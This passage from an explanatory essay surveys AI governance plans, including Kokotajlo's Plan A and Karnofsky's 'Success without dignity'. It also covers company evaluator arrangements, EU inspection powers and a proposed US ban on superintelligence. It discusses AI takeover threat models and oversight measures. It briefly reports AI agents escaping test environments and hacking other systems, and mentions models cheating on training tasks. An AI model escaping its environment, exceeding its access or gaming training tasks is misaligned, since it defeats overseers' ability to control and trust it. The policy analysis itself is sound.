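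In about 100 war games run by Kokotajlo's team, players representing America and China quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI had gone out of control. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so even a one-sided slowdown would slow China somewhat. The slowdown could also begin before any treaty, for instance with a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

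Some people think Plan A is too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI, the research institute that warns of an arms race, doubts it would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He thinks its best feature is that it might produce evidence persuading leaders to halt AI development altogether. Plan A treats a full halt as a serious option, but raises the concern that a later government would abandon it before anyone had solved the underlying problems.

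Openness also conflicts with delay. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that if researchers can publish freely, somebody will probably discover an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make chip inspections useless. The commenter wanted laws against sharing such discoveries. Another reader asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew the secret algorithm, since either could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for two suspicious governments to trust a deal. Another option is to restrict computing power much more heavily and let research continue slowly, which one commenter thought might give a delay of 15 to 30 years.

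The deal also leaves many later decisions open. In *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's writers told a critic that the team had debated how much structure to impose and chose to let countries settle many questions case by case. So somebody would still have to decide when to allow more capable AI, much as the Oversight Committee does. They would have more time and better evidence than that committee, but they could still choose wrongly.

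Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the Plan A scenario mixes description, prediction and recommendation, and that its detail makes it seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly. A story in which a policy succeeds can't show that the policy would succeed in reality, but it can expose difficulties that a short proposal would hide. In the post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asks people to write equally detailed scenarios for competing proposals, which would allow their awkward parts to be compared with Plan A's.

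### If nobody chooses especially well

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had written success stories in which a leading AI company and a standards organisation make many good decisions. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he argues that people might avoid an AI takeover even without those good decisions. The title is a reply to the gloomier idea, associated with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, that humanity's best remaining hope is to "die with dignity" by at least making a serious effort.

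Karnofsky argues that fairly simple safety methods might be enough for the first AIs that are roughly as capable as people. If so, developers could run huge numbers of them to work on alignment, improve security and watch for dangerous systems. This wouldn't require unusually wise companies or a sweeping agreement between governments. He thinks this offers a real chance of success but doesn't consider it a reason to relax.

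Plan A uses the same kind of AI workforce, but gives it years instead of months and puts safeguards around it. The two views therefore disagree mainly about how much has to go right first. If Karnofsky is correct, modest improvements are worth making wherever people can make them, because they could decide the outcome even if no president ever adopts a plan. For example, a company might remove training tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, or protect its models a little better from theft.

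His argument is less reassuring about the production web or gradual disempowerment, because it concerns takeover by misaligned AI. Alignment good enough to prevent a takeover might still leave workers without bargaining power.

### What governments and companies are doing now

The newest arrangements at AI companies mostly give the people in charge better evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information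 and ask for delays.

Evaluators like these would have helped the Oversight Committee, which had to rely largely on OpenBrain's own staff. But they only supply evidence, and the companies still decide whether to act on it. Each arrangement also covers only one developer. If evaluators persuaded Anthropic to delay a model, its customers could switch to a competitor, so the company might come to see evaluators as a handicap unless its rivals had them too. Kokotajlo considers outside auditors a good fallback if full transparency proves impossible, but points out that the public then has to trust the auditors.

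European law reaches more companies. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission examines one provider at a time, but the rules cover everyone who sells such models in Europe, so they also change what companies can gain by cutting corners. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. It might pay that to win a race, but would find it harder to give up the European market.

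The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission would be like the British institute in *AI 2027*, which never sees the systems OpenBrain uses only in-house, and would have no power over a decision like the one about Agent-4.

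The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, addresses the whole situation more directly. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban is close to the first step of Plan A.

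A ban would stop American companies from having to race one another, because none could gain by continuing. It wouldn't bind China, so its supporters would still have to answer the argument that wins the vote in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answers that slowing America would also slow China, but this becomes less convincing as Chinese companies rely less on American research. A treaty with inspections would be a better answer, and a domestic law could give American negotiators something to offer.

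The evaluators and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models both target developers. Neither requires a power company that buys AI to keep its manual control room open, or a hospital to keep training radiologists.
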